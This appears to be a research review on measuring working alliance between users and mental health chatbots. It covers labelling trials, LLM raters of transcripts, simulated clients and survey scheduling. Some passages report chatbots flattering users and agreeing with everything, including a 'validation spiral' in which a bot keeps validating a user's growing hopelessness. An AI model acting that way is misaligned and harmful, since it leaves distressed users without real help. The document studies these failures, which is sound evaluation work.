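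In *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, satisfaction with the treatment rose from 4.22 in week 4 to 4.49 in week 8, while the alliance score for Pat, the AI agent, stayed at 4.10. This is weak evidence that the two forms measure different things, since the scores should have moved together if both measured the same general approval. But different parents answered in different weeks, and the satisfaction form covered the whole program, including the human therapist.

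The Woebot and Wysa studies did not measure satisfaction, so they can't rule out that their alliance scores reflect only satisfaction with the app. An evaluator could test this by adding two or three questions on satisfaction and ease of use. If the alliance score still predicts who does their exercises after adjusting for those answers, it measures more than satisfaction.

### A human coach disguised as an AI

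If the score reflects a relationship with a particular partner, it might change when people believe the partner is a machine. Barger (2025) tested this in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*. All 52 participants, graduate students who had been coached before, talked for an hour with a professional human coach about a personal goal, but half of them believed the coach was an AI.

To make this credible, Barger gave each of the five coaches an avatar with matching hair, skin and glasses. The avatar copied the coach's facial expressions live on a video call, and software made the coach's voice slightly robotic. The coaches could not see or hear the disguise, and they guessed which kind of session they were in only about 7% of the time. Most participants believed what they had been told.

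After the session, everyone completed the WAI-SR with seven response options, for a maximum total of 84. Barger expected higher scores for the human coaches. The averages were 74.50 for coaches who appeared as themselves and 72.73 for the supposed AIs, and the difference was not significant (p = .48).

A human did all the coaching, so the experiment does not prove that AI coaches form equally good alliances. It suggests that a label, an avatar and a strange voice together do not lower the score very much, but even this is uncertain. Barger calculated that she needed 102 participants to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. She had half that number, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of the "AI" to nearly 7 points in favour of the human.

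A ceiling effect may also have hidden differences, since an average score of 74.50 is about 6.2 out of 7 per item. The bond items in CanRelax, a relaxation app for people with cancer, also have a ceiling effect.

Barger mentions another possible explanation for flat results like hers. Some coaching researchers think alliance scores largely reflect the client's general ability to form satisfying relationships, and find the scores hardly change over a course of coaching. If so, a warm and trusting person will give a high score to almost any competent helper. Researchers can test this by having the same people rate several partners, as Xu and colleagues did, but the partners need to differ more than Wysa and Youper do.

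### The Swedish trial with true and false labels

A larger experiment did include real AI. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 Swedish adults to six groups. Five groups took the same nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, with exercises such as facing feared social situations, and the sixth was put on a waiting list. Four of the five therapy groups also received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

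The four feedback groups crossed the true source of the feedback with the source that participants were told about:

| Feedback written by | Participants told | People assigned | Average belief at the end (0 = certain it was AI, 100 = certain it was human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |

Ten psychology students at the end of their training and three licensed psychologists wrote the human feedback. OpenAI models wrote the rest, with instructions to match the style and clinical content of a human therapist. A licensed psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them. Participants rated the alliance every week with the six-item Session Alliance Inventory.

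The alliance grew during treatment in all four groups. The true source (p = .17), the stated source (p = .56) and whether the two matched (p = .76) made no detectable difference. Before the trial, 74% of people had rated the treatment as more credible when they imagined a human giving the feedback, but any doubts they had about AI did not show up in their alliance scores.

This is the best experiment on the question so far, but it doesn't rule out fairly large effects. Hlynsson and colleagues planned for 480 participants but stopped early, with about 44 people in each feedback group. They describe their results on true and stated source as a failure to detect an effect, which is different from evidence that there is none. They also don't report the size or direction of the true source's effect on the alliance, so readers can't tell how large a difference the trial could have missed.

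The labels were not very convincing either. All participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them, which was ethical but gave them a reason to doubt the labels. By the end, people who had been told "AI" and people who had been told "human" differed by only 20 points on the 100-point belief scale. Those who received AI feedback with a human label leaned towards thinking it was AI. Only about half of the participants answered this question, and they answered after treatment, when their results may have influenced their guess.

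The group told "AI" scored 0.65 points lower on alliance than the group told "human", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.86 points lower to 1.57 points higher. As a rough estimate, if alliance changes in proportion to belief, going from certain that the partner is human to certain that it is an AI would have five times the effect. The interval would then be about 14 points lower to 8 points higher on a six-item form, which rules out very little.

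Labels do change people's judgements in other settings. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* describes an experiment in which people judged written therapy conversations. Once they knew who had written what, they rated the human text much higher for empathy, accuracy and professionalism. Those people had only read the conversations, whereas a patient who has used the feedback for nine weeks has better evidence about its value and may care less about the label. The readers also knew the source for certain, while the Swedish patients were guessing, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

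### Symptoms and alliance in the same trial

The trial's main purpose was to compare symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 68, social anxiety fell by 13.64 points more in the groups that took the course than in the waiting group. After treatment, people with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had set 3.32 points as the largest acceptable disadvantage, so they could not conclude that AI feedback was as good as human feedback.

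The study also did not show that feedback helped. People who took the course without feedback improved about as much, although only 20 of those 44 supplied final data. The online course was the same for everyone and probably produced most of the improvement, and participants may have had it in mind when they answered questions about goals and tasks. If so, changing who wrote one message a week might barely change the alliance score, even if the scale measures alliance well.

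Hlynsson and colleagues also looked at whether the alliance came before improvement. They averaged the weekly scores into three phases and fitted a cross-lagged model, which predicts each measure from both measures in the phase before. A higher alliance predicted lower anxiety in the next phase (b = -0.11, p = .037), while anxiety did not predict the later alliance (p = .26). For two people with equal anxiety, the model predicts about 1.1 points less anxiety in the next phase for the one whose alliance score is 10 points higher.

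This is mildly encouraging for validity, since a score that only measured politeness should not predict recovery. But the analysis included only 86 people, and the researchers warn that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran. The analysis also compares different people with each other, so someone who is generally optimistic could report a good alliance early and improve later without the first causing the second. The researchers tried a model that separates stable differences between people from changes within each person, but they had too little data to fit it.

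The paper states that the pattern held whatever the source of the feedback, but it reports only one model for all four feedback groups together. Separate results for AI and human feedback would have been more useful. If the alliance predicted improvement only when a human wrote the feedback, the score would mean something different for AI feedback, even with equal averages.

The researchers registered the trial in April 2026, eight months after recruitment began, and one of them had received fees from OpenAI in the previous three years.

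### Can an AI earn an alliance, or does the scale miss the difference?

The source may have made so little difference because an AI can form a real alliance, or because the questionnaire cannot measure what is special about a human partner.

The case for a real alliance with an AI rests on how researchers measure alliance, which is mostly by asking clients. The client is the one who has to keep the diary or go to the party, so the relationship can help only through how the client experiences it. Barger gives the same reason for trusting clients' ratings over coaches'. A human therapist may find a client tedious but hide it so well that the client's answers don't reflect it, and few researchers would call those answers invalid. On this view, an AI's lack of private feelings shouldn't count against an alliance with it either.

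On this view, we should expect the null results. If clients respond to what a helper does, similar behaviour should produce similar scores. Barger's coaches were the same people in both conditions and did not know which one they were in, so they behaved the same way. The Swedish researchers told their model to imitate therapists.

Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, reject the comparison with human therapy. They argue that a therapist and client can only meaningfully agree if they could also disagree. Therapists question their clients' beliefs, which sometimes causes a rupture (a breakdown in the alliance, such as an argument or a loss of trust). Repairing the rupture can strengthen the alliance and give the client new insight. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users and flatter them leaves out the questioning, the rupture and the repair.

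Cadena and colleagues redefine each part of the alliance for such a chatbot. The apparent bond is the user's perception that the system is on their side. Agreement on goals is the system repeating the user's goals back, and agreement on tasks is the user and the system going along with each other. A user could therefore give every item the top score without the negotiation that the items were written to measure.

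Cadena and colleagues propose a different term, the "digital therapeutic nexus", with three levels. At the informational level, a system answers questions, such as by explaining a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, it responds warmly to personal troubles but avoids confrontation. Only a transformational system draws on the user's history, challenges them when this would help, and notices and repairs ruptures. If a user could not sleep after a divorce and feared that everyone was sick of them, a supportive system would comfort them and list general advice. A transformational one would ask about the divorce and the people in the user's life, work out a plan with them, and renegotiate it if it went wrong. Cadena and colleagues think that no current system reaches this level, and that researchers should use alliance scales only with systems that do.

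Fifteen Wysa users complained that the bot had misunderstood them, and one then wrote, "Don't worry. I will figure it out by myself and you're amazing!" Beatty and colleagues take such messages as a sign of acceptance and compare the misunderstandings to ruptures in therapy. But this user has given up on getting help and is comforting the bot. A therapist who heard this from a client would need to repair the alliance, even though the client might still answer "always" to the questionnaire item "respect each other".

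Still, the proposal is a theoretical argument, and nobody has yet tested the three levels on real conversations. Its standard would also disqualify much human therapy. Many clients go along with whatever the therapist suggests, and some short treatments end without a single disagreement. Cadena and colleagues also require a transformational system to work without human supervision, which seems to have little to do with the quality of a relationship. The AI in the Swedish trial would fail for that reason alone, because a psychologist read its messages. And if researchers never gave the questionnaire to users of flattering chatbots, they could not find out whether those users score as highly as clients with a real working agreement.

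The first view is more convincing for the bond than for goals and tasks. A user who feels comfortable and understood can hardly be wrong about feeling that way. But agreement on goals and tasks involves two parties, so a user can be wrong about it. Someone may believe that a bot is helping them drink less when its script only covers sleep. There is no agreement in that case, though the user's feeling of agreement is real and might even help for a while.

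Neither Barger nor Hlynsson and colleagues could settle the dispute, because both kept the helper's behaviour as similar as possible and mainly changed who the helper was, or seemed to be. A more informative experiment would vary the helper's behaviour and tell everyone that they were talking to an AI. The researcher would randomly assign people to a bot that negotiates a goal and sticks to it, or to an equally friendly bot that agrees with everything and then drifts off the goal. If the goal and task scores fell for the second bot, they would be measuring something about the working relationship. If all three scores stayed the same, the critics would have a strong case.

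Scores seem able to respond to a helper's behaviour. In the 2005 exercise study, the friendlier version of Laura scored slightly higher on bond than the impersonal one, though the effect was fragile. Barger describes an eight-week study in which employees of a financial company used Wysa and did not develop a working alliance. They treated the bot as a tool and did not seem to mind. Most still reached their goal of becoming more resilient. So people do not automatically give chatbots high scores. For now, a high score is fair evidence that users feel well treated, but much weaker evidence that they and the chatbot are working towards the same thing.

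### What a study should report

An evaluator who wants others to accept a score as a measure of alliance should publish:

- The exact wording of the items, where users answered them, and how many of the people invited did so.
- The average and spread for each subscale, with the share of users who gave the top answer to every item.
- A factor analysis of the chatbot users' own answers.
- Correlations with a second alliance measure and with satisfaction, from the same people.
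- Results for a version of the chatbot that should score worse, such as one that ignores the user's goal.
- A test of measurement invariance, if the study compares the chatbot with human helpers. Without one, it should make no claim that the two are equal.
- What users believed they were talking to, measured during the study as well as at the end, if the source is hidden or disputed.

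## Rating the alliance from transcripts and simulated users

An observer who took no part in the conversation, either a trained person or a language model, can also rate the alliance by reading the transcript and filling in the inventory. This is appealing for chatbots because the transcript already exists and most users ignore surveys, as they did with Woebot and Wysa.

### From transcript to score

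The rater needs the transcript of a whole session or a long stretch of one, because two people can agree on a goal in the first minutes and drop it later. Researchers then choose whose point of view the rater takes. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tells a language model that it is the client, shows it the dialogue and asks it a questionnaire item, such as whether what it does in therapy will help it change. The model picks one of the five WAI-SR options, from "seldom" to "always", and quotes the lines that support its choice.

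*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses the model as an outside expert. Its scale runs from 1 (very strong evidence against a statement) to 7 (very strong evidence in favour), and 4 means no evidence. That midpoint is useful because a rater using the client's form has to choose a frequency even after finding nothing about whether the counsellor likes the client.

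A model can give different ratings to the same text on different runs. To limit this variation, Li and colleagues turned off randomness in the model's answers, while Chen and colleagues averaged three runs of each rating. Chen and colleagues also found that scores became more consistent when the prompt required the model to cite specific cues. The item scores can then be averaged as they are for a client's questionnaire.

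### Agreement with clients and with other observers

Li and colleagues used 793 text sessions between professional counsellors and 82 clients on a Chinese counselling platform. The clients had completed the WAI-SR after each session. GPT-4o, which could see the clients' answers, drafted an explanation for each of the 9,516 item ratings, and two licensed counselling experts corrected the drafts. Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the ratings and explain them. The result is called CARE. They tested it on clients whose sessions were not in its training data, and compared several raters by how well their scores correlated with the clients' own:

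| Rater | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's counsellor | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | .24 | .36 | .26 |
| GPT-4o without training | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without training | .42 | .49 | .40 |
| CARE trained on ratings only | .45 | .45 | .44 |
| CARE trained on ratings and explanations | .52 | .50 | .46 |

CARE's best correlation, .52, corresponds to 27% of the variance in clients' goal scores. It did much better than the counsellors, who had been in the conversation, but the comparison is a little unfair to them. They used the counsellor's form of the inventory to rate how they themselves saw the alliance, while CARE learned to predict the client's answers.

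The reported correlations also make CARE look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues picked the best version from each training run by its correlation on the held-out clients, then reported results for those same clients. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. Giving every session the clients' average goal score would produce a mean squared error of about 1.04. CARE's error was 1.00, hardly better, and GPT-4o's was 2.03. CARE is therefore better at ranking sessions than at estimating the score a client would give.

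The correlations pool all the sessions, about ten per client, so a model could do fairly well by distinguishing contented clients from discontented ones, without detecting changes in any one client's alliance.

Chen and colleagues measured only the bond, which they call rapport. They used four items from an observer's version of the WAI, covering mutual liking, mutual trust, the client's confidence in the therapist and the client's sense of being appreciated. Six trained students rated 200 segments of transcribed therapy. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had an intraclass correlation of .81 with theirs (95% confidence interval .75 to .86), where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation among the students was .72. For five newer models given the same prompt, the correlations ranged from .70 to .87.

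The .81 is far higher than CARE's .46 for the bond, but the two figures measure different things. The .81 is the reliability of averaged ratings, which is higher than the agreement between single ratings. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini and the students was .68. More importantly, the students were also observers and knew no more about the client's feelings than the model did. Chen and colleagues point out that clients' and observers' ratings are not strongly related, and that clients' ratings predict outcomes better.

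Surprisingly, across 119,233 client utterances, rapport in one session, as measured by a model, did not predict how much clients disclosed in the next (β = -0.003, 95% confidence interval -0.017 to 0.012). Trust may not make people disclose more, or the model may have been measuring something other than the client's trust.

Both studies are about human therapists. A chatbot's wording is more uniformly warm, which may give a rater less evidence, so an evaluator can't assume that a correlation of .5 would hold for chatbots.

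### When a model plays the client too

Developers often want a score before any real person has used their system, so they have a second model play the client. In *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MusPsy, a dataset of 1,400 simulated clients with about six sessions each. For each client, GPT-4o extracts a profile and a goal for each session from a published case report. A language model then drafts short versions of all the sessions together to keep them consistent, and expands each one into a full conversation, writing both speakers' lines. GPT-4o and two human experts rated the results with the 12-item WAI. Alliance scores generally rose from session to session, though goal agreement fell slightly at the sixth.

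*PsychEval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to turn 369 case reports into courses of counselling averaging 7.6 sessions, in five schools of therapy and a mixed approach. A model acting as an independent supervisor then fills in the WAI. *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) generates single sessions of 40 turns. Its counsellor is a group of models that each specialise in one technique, such as asking questions or reflecting the client's words back. Another model plays a client whose attitude is positive, neutral or negative.

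An outside rater completes the inventory in these three projects, but in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026), the simulated patient does. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays 15 patients with alcohol use disorder. Each patient has ten internal states, such as hopelessness and motivation, which the model re-rates on a scale of 1 to 5 after every message from the AI therapist. After each of up to four weekly sessions, a model in the patient's role completes the full 36-item WAI. Between sessions it also describes the patient's week, in which the patient may relapse, quit therapy or die by suicide.

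*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) uses simulated users to search for harmful conversations rather than to calculate an average score. Each simulated user has a distress level and a trust level between 0 and 1. Empathic replies raise trust and lower distress, and dismissive replies do the opposite. A search algorithm chooses the user's next move, such as seeking validation or hinting at a crisis, and favours moves that have led to failures before. A separate model labels the failures.

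The search found 67 different failures in three open mental health chatbots, although all three had handled at least 85% of direct statements about suicide properly. The most common type, with 19 cases, was the "validation spiral", in which the user expresses hopelessness, the bot calls the feeling understandable, and the user says something bleaker. After a dozen turns, the bot is still only agreeing. Three practitioners who read a sample of transcripts found these cases concerning. But the search could make the simulated user more distressed whatever the bot said, so the transcripts show how a bot responds to someone who is getting worse, not that the bot caused it.

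### What the score means when nobody felt anything

The WAI's questions are about a client's experience, which a simulated client may not have. If it has none, the score is a model's estimate of how a client in that conversation would answer. *PsyEvo* (2026), a paper on a counselling agent that reuses the MusPsy and PsychEval tests, calls such results "evaluator-assessed outcomes", which is a more accurate name than "alliance".

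Such an estimate can still describe the counsellor's behaviour. If a bot never asks what the client wants, a low goal score is informative even though no client was disappointed. But some of the agreement comes from the set-up. In MusPsy, one model writes both speakers and is given the session's goal in advance. The client therefore accepts the goal, and a high goal score mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that goal agreement fell in the sixth session because deeper goals are harder for clients to accept, but the drop may equally come from how the model tends to write dialogue.

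A questionnaire completed by a simulated patient has a similar problem. Steenstra and colleagues checked their simulated patients by assigning each one a level of hopelessness and having it complete a standard hopelessness scale. The assigned levels and the scale scores correlated at .97. This correlation shows that the model can follow a description, which is necessary, but it isn't evidence that a real patient would react to the therapist in the same way. Nine clinicians and graduate students who read the transcripts rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. Some complained of overly dramatic language and of two AIs stuck in a loop.

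TherapyProbe explicitly builds in the assumption that empathy raises trust. The user's trust could therefore keep rising during a validation spiral, and an alliance score based on that trust would look excellent in the same conversations that worried the practitioners.

### How these ratings go wrong

Raters can mistake polite wording for a good relationship. In one of Li and colleagues' sessions, the client arrived ten minutes late after falling asleep, and later stopped answering for a while. The client rated the bond 1.25. CARE rated it 4.25, citing the counsellor's patience and the client's "Sorry" and "Thanks". The quotations were accurate, so checking them alone would not have revealed the error. Evaluators can test for this error by adding courtesies to an otherwise unchanged transcript and seeing whether the score rises. They can also compare scores with behaviour, such as shorter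 answers or leaving early.

In a less obvious example from MAGneT, Mandal and colleagues removed the model that plans the therapy. Ratings of collaboration fell from 3.43 to 3.29 on a 0-to-6 scale of counselling skill, while the WAI goal score rose from 4.78 to 4.82 out of 7. The rise is too small to mean much, but one would expect agreement on goals to fall when the counsellor has no plan.

Simulated clients are often too agreeable. Wang and colleagues admit that they paid too little attention to clients who resist treatment, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that published case reports contain few of them. Signs of the problem are scores that rise almost every session, very few low ratings and no clients who quit. In the real sessions used for CARE, clients' scores had a standard deviation of about 1 on the five-point scale, so a much narrower spread in simulated scores is suspicious.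 Steenstra and colleagues check for excessive agreeableness by including a cruel therapist and a self-help booklet that the simulated patient reads instead of having a conversation. If the cruel therapist earned a decent alliance score, the patients would be too easy to please.

A model may also favour text like its own. GPT-4o helped to build MusPsy and then judged it, while Steenstra and colleagues used Gemini models for the patients and for some of the therapists. TherapyProbe's failure detector belongs to the same family as one of the chatbots it judged. If favouritism inflates a system's lead, the lead should shrink when a different judge rates it. MusPsy's lead over its nearest rival barely changed, from 0.44 points with GPT-4o as judge to 0.43 with human experts. Mandal and colleagues repeated their ratings with a judge from another company and again found their system ahead. These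 checks are reassuring, but they would miss a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for warm wording.

Finally, the label "working alliance" covers different questionnaires. Chen and colleagues' four items leave out goals and tasks, so their .81 is not evidence that a model can rate those. TherapyProbe's "alliance rupture" category covers dismissive or inattentive replies and is unrelated to WAI items. Even the same 12 items can be rated on different scales. The prompt in *PsychEval* specifies ratings from 1 to 5, but its average WAI score is 7.26, so the ratings must have been converted. MAGneT uses 1 to 7. Comparing any two of these numbers therefore requires checking the prompt and the range for each.

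### What transcript ratings are good for

Screening is the most promising use. Suppose an evaluator uses CARE to flag the tenth of sessions with the lowest predicted bond. With a correlation of .46, and if both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 30% of the flagged sessions would also be in the lowest tenth by the clients' own ratings, compared with 10% of sessions picked at random. That is accurate enough to decide which transcripts a person should read first, but not to decide anything about one user.

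Li and colleagues ran CARE on 2,236 further sessions and looked at a counsellor with low scores. CARE's explanations described vague suggestions, goals that drifted and too many replies of "mm-hmm". A chatbot developer could use similar comments to find out which part of a script makes users disengage.

Raters can also search for ruptures, which a session-wide average may hide. TherapyProbe's detector does this with modest accuracy. On segments that trained people had labelled, 69% of its rupture warnings were right, and it found 67% of the ruptures. The researchers had selected those segments from simulated conversations to include every type of failure. Ruptures are probably rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

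Transcript ratings can also cover users who skip the survey. The evaluator first checks the ratings against respondents' survey answers, then compares predicted scores for respondents and nonrespondents. If the nonrespondents' predicted scores are much lower, the survey average is probably too high. This works only if the rater is about as accurate for nonrespondents as for respondents, and a user who leaves after three polite messages provides little evidence for a rating.

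Transcript ratings and simulated users don't replace asking people. Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a user said yes just to end the conversation, or from simulated users how many real users would do so. Chen and colleagues recommend using their ratings only for large-scale research until someone has tested them against expert judgement and patients' outcomes. The test still missing for chatbots is simple. Researchers would collect WAI-SR answers from a few hundred users, have a model rate the same conversations without access to the answers, and publish the correlation and average error for each subscale.

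## Measuring over repeated sessions

To find out whether a working alliance grows, evaluators have to survey the same users more than once, but most chatbot users leave before the second survey. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the average score can fall even while the remaining users' scores rise. The published figures for Clare, a mental health chatbot that people can text or phone, are an example of this.

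### How a rise can look like a fall

Clare uses a language model to offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness and self-compassion. Researchers recruited adults through online advertisements from November 2023. Of the 527 who filled in the first survey, 348 then used Clare and completed the WAI-SR 3 to 5 days later. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) reports that their average score was 3.76. The company behind Clare funded the study and employed Schäfer.

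Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed the same users for eight weeks. Only 53 reached week 4, and 21 reached week 8. The average at week 4 was 3.40, so a reader who compares the two papers might conclude that the alliance fell by 0.36 points in a month. But the 3.76 describes all 348 users, including the 295 who had gone by week 4. The 53 who stayed had started at 3.20:

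| Users | Days 3 to 5 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 348 active users | 3.76 | | |
| The 53 who reached week 4 | 3.20 | 3.40 | |
| The 21 who reached week 8 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.34 |

Scores rose in both groups that had more than one score. Surprisingly, the first column shows that people who stayed longer had started with a weaker alliance. The averages imply that the 295 who left had started at about 3.86. The baseline report states that completers and non-completers both began with a strong alliance, but the starting scores of 3.20 and 2.91 are below 3.45, the researchers' threshold for "high".

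Distress may explain part of why users who left had rated the alliance higher than those who stayed. Users with more anxiety and depression gave Clare higher alliance scores (r = .37) and were also more likely to leave. Men rated the alliance higher than women did (3.88 against 3.65), and their share fell from 48% of active users to 21% of those who reached week 4. Neither difference looks large enough to account for the whole gap.

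The rise among the 53 is itself uncertain. It averaged 0.20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.42, and there was no comparison group. If a bad mood or an awkward first call had lowered some early scores, those scores would tend to rise again without any change in the relationship.

Schäfer and colleagues cite an average dropout rate of about 22% in studies of conversational agents, with a range from 0% to 83%. By week 8, 94% of Clare's active users were counted as lost, but this figure combines people who stopped using Clare with people who stopped answering questionnaires. Someone who talked with Clare every day but ignored the survey was counted as lost. Evaluators should report the two kinds of loss separately and give the starting scores of both those who stayed and those who left.

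### When to ask, and how often

Before users have talked with the bot, they can rate their expectations but not the alliance. Expectations are worth measuring because they affect the later alliance score. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) found that people who expected more from the relaxation app CanRelax at the start reported a stronger alliance in week 4.

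The first alliance score should come early enough to include people who will soon leave, but after more than one conversation. Six of the text-based therapy studies in *Responsible Relations* measured alliance in the second or third week or after the third session. That is sensible for therapy, where most clients are still attending by then, but the end of the first week is safer for a chatbot. The Clare researchers waited until week 4 to give a second alliance questionnaire, the mobile Agnew measure, because they judged that users need a longer acquaintance before answering it. As a result, only 21 people have two scores on it, and nobody who left before week 4 has any.

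Therapy researchers often schedule questionnaires by session. In *The experience of closeness and distance in the therapeutic relationship*, patients rated the alliance at sessions 5, 15 and 28. With weekly sessions, this is almost the same as scheduling by date. But chatbot users may have five conversations on one bad day and then none for two weeks. The 53 users who reached week 4 had made an average of 3.3 calls to Clare, so a questionnaire after the fifth call would probably have missed most of them and reached the most frequent callers. It is better to schedule questionnaires by week and also count conversations, so that the analysis can use either.

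The form should also record the date of the user's last conversation and the date on which they answered. Clare's remaining users sent an average of 10 messages in the first week but fewer than 3 in the fourth, so some may have been rating a conversation they only partly remembered. Users could also fill in Clare's questionnaires late, and the papers treat "week 4" and "week 8" as scheduled times. The last questionnaire is scheduled for day 76 in the baseline report, nearly week 11.

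With four weeks between questionnaires, 295 of Clare's 348 users have only one alliance score. A shorter questionnaire can be given more often. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to one of two AI-delivered therapies or a waiting list for four weeks. The therapy groups completed the six-item Session Alliance Inventory every week. Their average scores rose from about 22 out of 30 in week 1 to about 25 in week 4. These averages appear to include whoever answered that week, so some of the rise could have come from people with lower scores no longer answering.

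Frequent questions may also change the people who answer them. Social anxiety fell by about half a standard deviation among people on the waiting list, who received no therapy but answered weekly questions about their symptoms. The researchers suspect that the questions led some people to notice what they were avoiding and confront it. Alliance items could have a similar effect, since a user asked each week whether they and the bot agree on goals may decide to set one. An evaluator can test for this effect by randomly assigning some users to answer only at the beginning and end, then comparing their final scores with everyone else's.

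This schedule would suit an eight-week study of a therapy chatbot:

| When | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Before the first conversation | Symptoms and expectations |
| Day 7 | WAI-SR |
| Weeks 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 | Session Alliance Inventory with reworded bond items, and one question about anything that went wrong |
| Weeks 4 and 8 | WAI-SR, symptoms, and the same question about anything that went wrong |
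| When a user has been silent for a week | The next scheduled form, plus the reason for stopping |

The weekly scores and the WAI-SR scores belong in separate analyses because they come from different forms. A study that needs one continuous series should use the short form every time.

### Logging how people use the bot

Among Clare's 53 users, those who wrote more messages tended to report a weaker alliance, so heavy use may not indicate a strong one. The rank correlations between message volume and the alliance scores ran from -.36 to -.28, while those for the number and length of calls were closer to zero. Users who felt misunderstood may have written more to explain themselves. About two thirds of the users both texted and called, and those who preferred calling may have written less. With so few users and several correlations tested, the pattern could also be partly chance.

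*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that people with a higher alliance used their chatbot more often but did not have longer sessions. A single "engagement" score would hide the difference between how often people return and how much they write.

A usable log contains the time of each message or call, its length, whether it was text or voice, and whether the user or the bot started it. Clare's platform recorded most of this automatically. The baseline report describes Clare as voice-only in this study, but according to the records, none of the 53 users who reached week 4 had used only voice. The follow-up's table of countries lists no German users among the 53 but three among the 21, even though the 21 are part of the 53. Keeping one row per person would help catch errors like this.

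Privacy can make logging difficult. In the AI therapy trial, the app encrypted all conversations on users' phones, and Hlynsson and colleagues have no record of how often anyone used it. So they can't tell whether the steady alliance scores came from people who used the app daily or from people who had opened it only twice. An app could keep the text private and still send researchers a daily count of messages, if users agree.

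### When the bot changes during the study

Unlike a human therapist, a chatbot may be replaced or altered between week 1 and week 8. Schäfer and colleagues report minor updates to Clare during their study. They state that the underlying model, therapeutic content and safety features stayed the same, but the details are proprietary. In the Swedish trial of written feedback, Hlynsson and colleagues used OpenAI's o4 for the first weeks and then GPT-5.1. Recruitment ran for months, so people who joined early received feedback from a different model than people who joined late.

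A change of persona can change alliance scores more than a month of use. In *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations* (2026), participants watched two videos and rated the working alliance after each. When a human appeared in the first video and an avatar in the second, scores fell 4.4 points further, on a scale from 12 to 60, than when a human appeared in both. That is about 0.37 points per item, nearly twice the average rise among Clare's users in a month. When the avatar came first, scores rose by 2 points relative to the group that saw a human in both videos. Participants watched videos rather than taking part in a conversation, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen if a familiar bot got a new name and voice.

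The log should also record each user's memory setting and the date of any reset. Users in the AI therapy trial complained that the assistant forgot what they had told it or repeated exercises, which they felt disrupted the alliance. Clare could remember selected information if the user consented, so two people in the same study might have talked to bots with quite different memories.

The simplest policy is to freeze the model, its instructions, the memory and the persona until the last user has finished. If the company can't do that, it can release the update in stages. For example, a randomly chosen half of the users could switch in week 4 and the rest in week 6, with everyone completing the short form just before week 4 and again in week 5. If the first half's scores drop by 0.3 points while the others' rise by 0.1, the best estimate of the update's effect is -0.4 points. If everyone switches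 on the same day, researchers can't separate the update's effect from that of anything else that happened that week.

### How large a change has to be for one person

Even with no update and no real change, a user won't give exactly the same answers twice. The standard error of measurement estimates how far a single score typically strays for this reason:

standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

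In the CanRelax study, Schläpfer and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.71 for the total alliance score and an internal consistency of .91. This gives 0.71 × √0.09, or about 0.21. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the error of the difference is larger by a factor of √2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the limit that 95% of purely random changes would stay within:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 0.21 ≈ 0.59

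On the 12-item form, a user would have to raise eight answers by one option each to exceed 0.59. The average rise among Clare's users, 0.20, equals raising two or three answers by one option. For any one person, a rise of that size is indistinguishable from noise.

The 0.59 is probably too low. Internal consistency comes from a single sitting, so it misses the effect of a bad night's sleep or a good day at work. *Responsiveness and minimum important change of the Pharmacotherapeutic Symptom Evaluation-20–Australian version*, a study of a questionnaire on medicine-related symptoms, instead took its reliability from people who answered twice and reported feeling about the same. If that kind of reliability were .80 for a chatbot's alliance score, the threshold would rise to 0.88. Evidence for human therapy is thin as well. The editorial *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research*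 lists reliability among the properties that lacked evidence in most of the studies Paap and colleagues reviewed. An evaluator can estimate it by asking 50 or so users to answer twice, two days apart, without using the bot in between. (Wysa's three-day retest doesn't serve this purpose, because users could keep talking with the bot.)

Group averages can detect much smaller changes because random errors partly cancel out. In *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache*, one patient had to improve by as much as 21 points before the change could be distinguished from error, compared with about 5 for a group. For 53 people, the 0.59 falls to 0.59 ÷ √53, or about 0.08. Clare's rise of 0.20 exceeds 0.08, but its confidence interval includes zero because users changed by different amounts.

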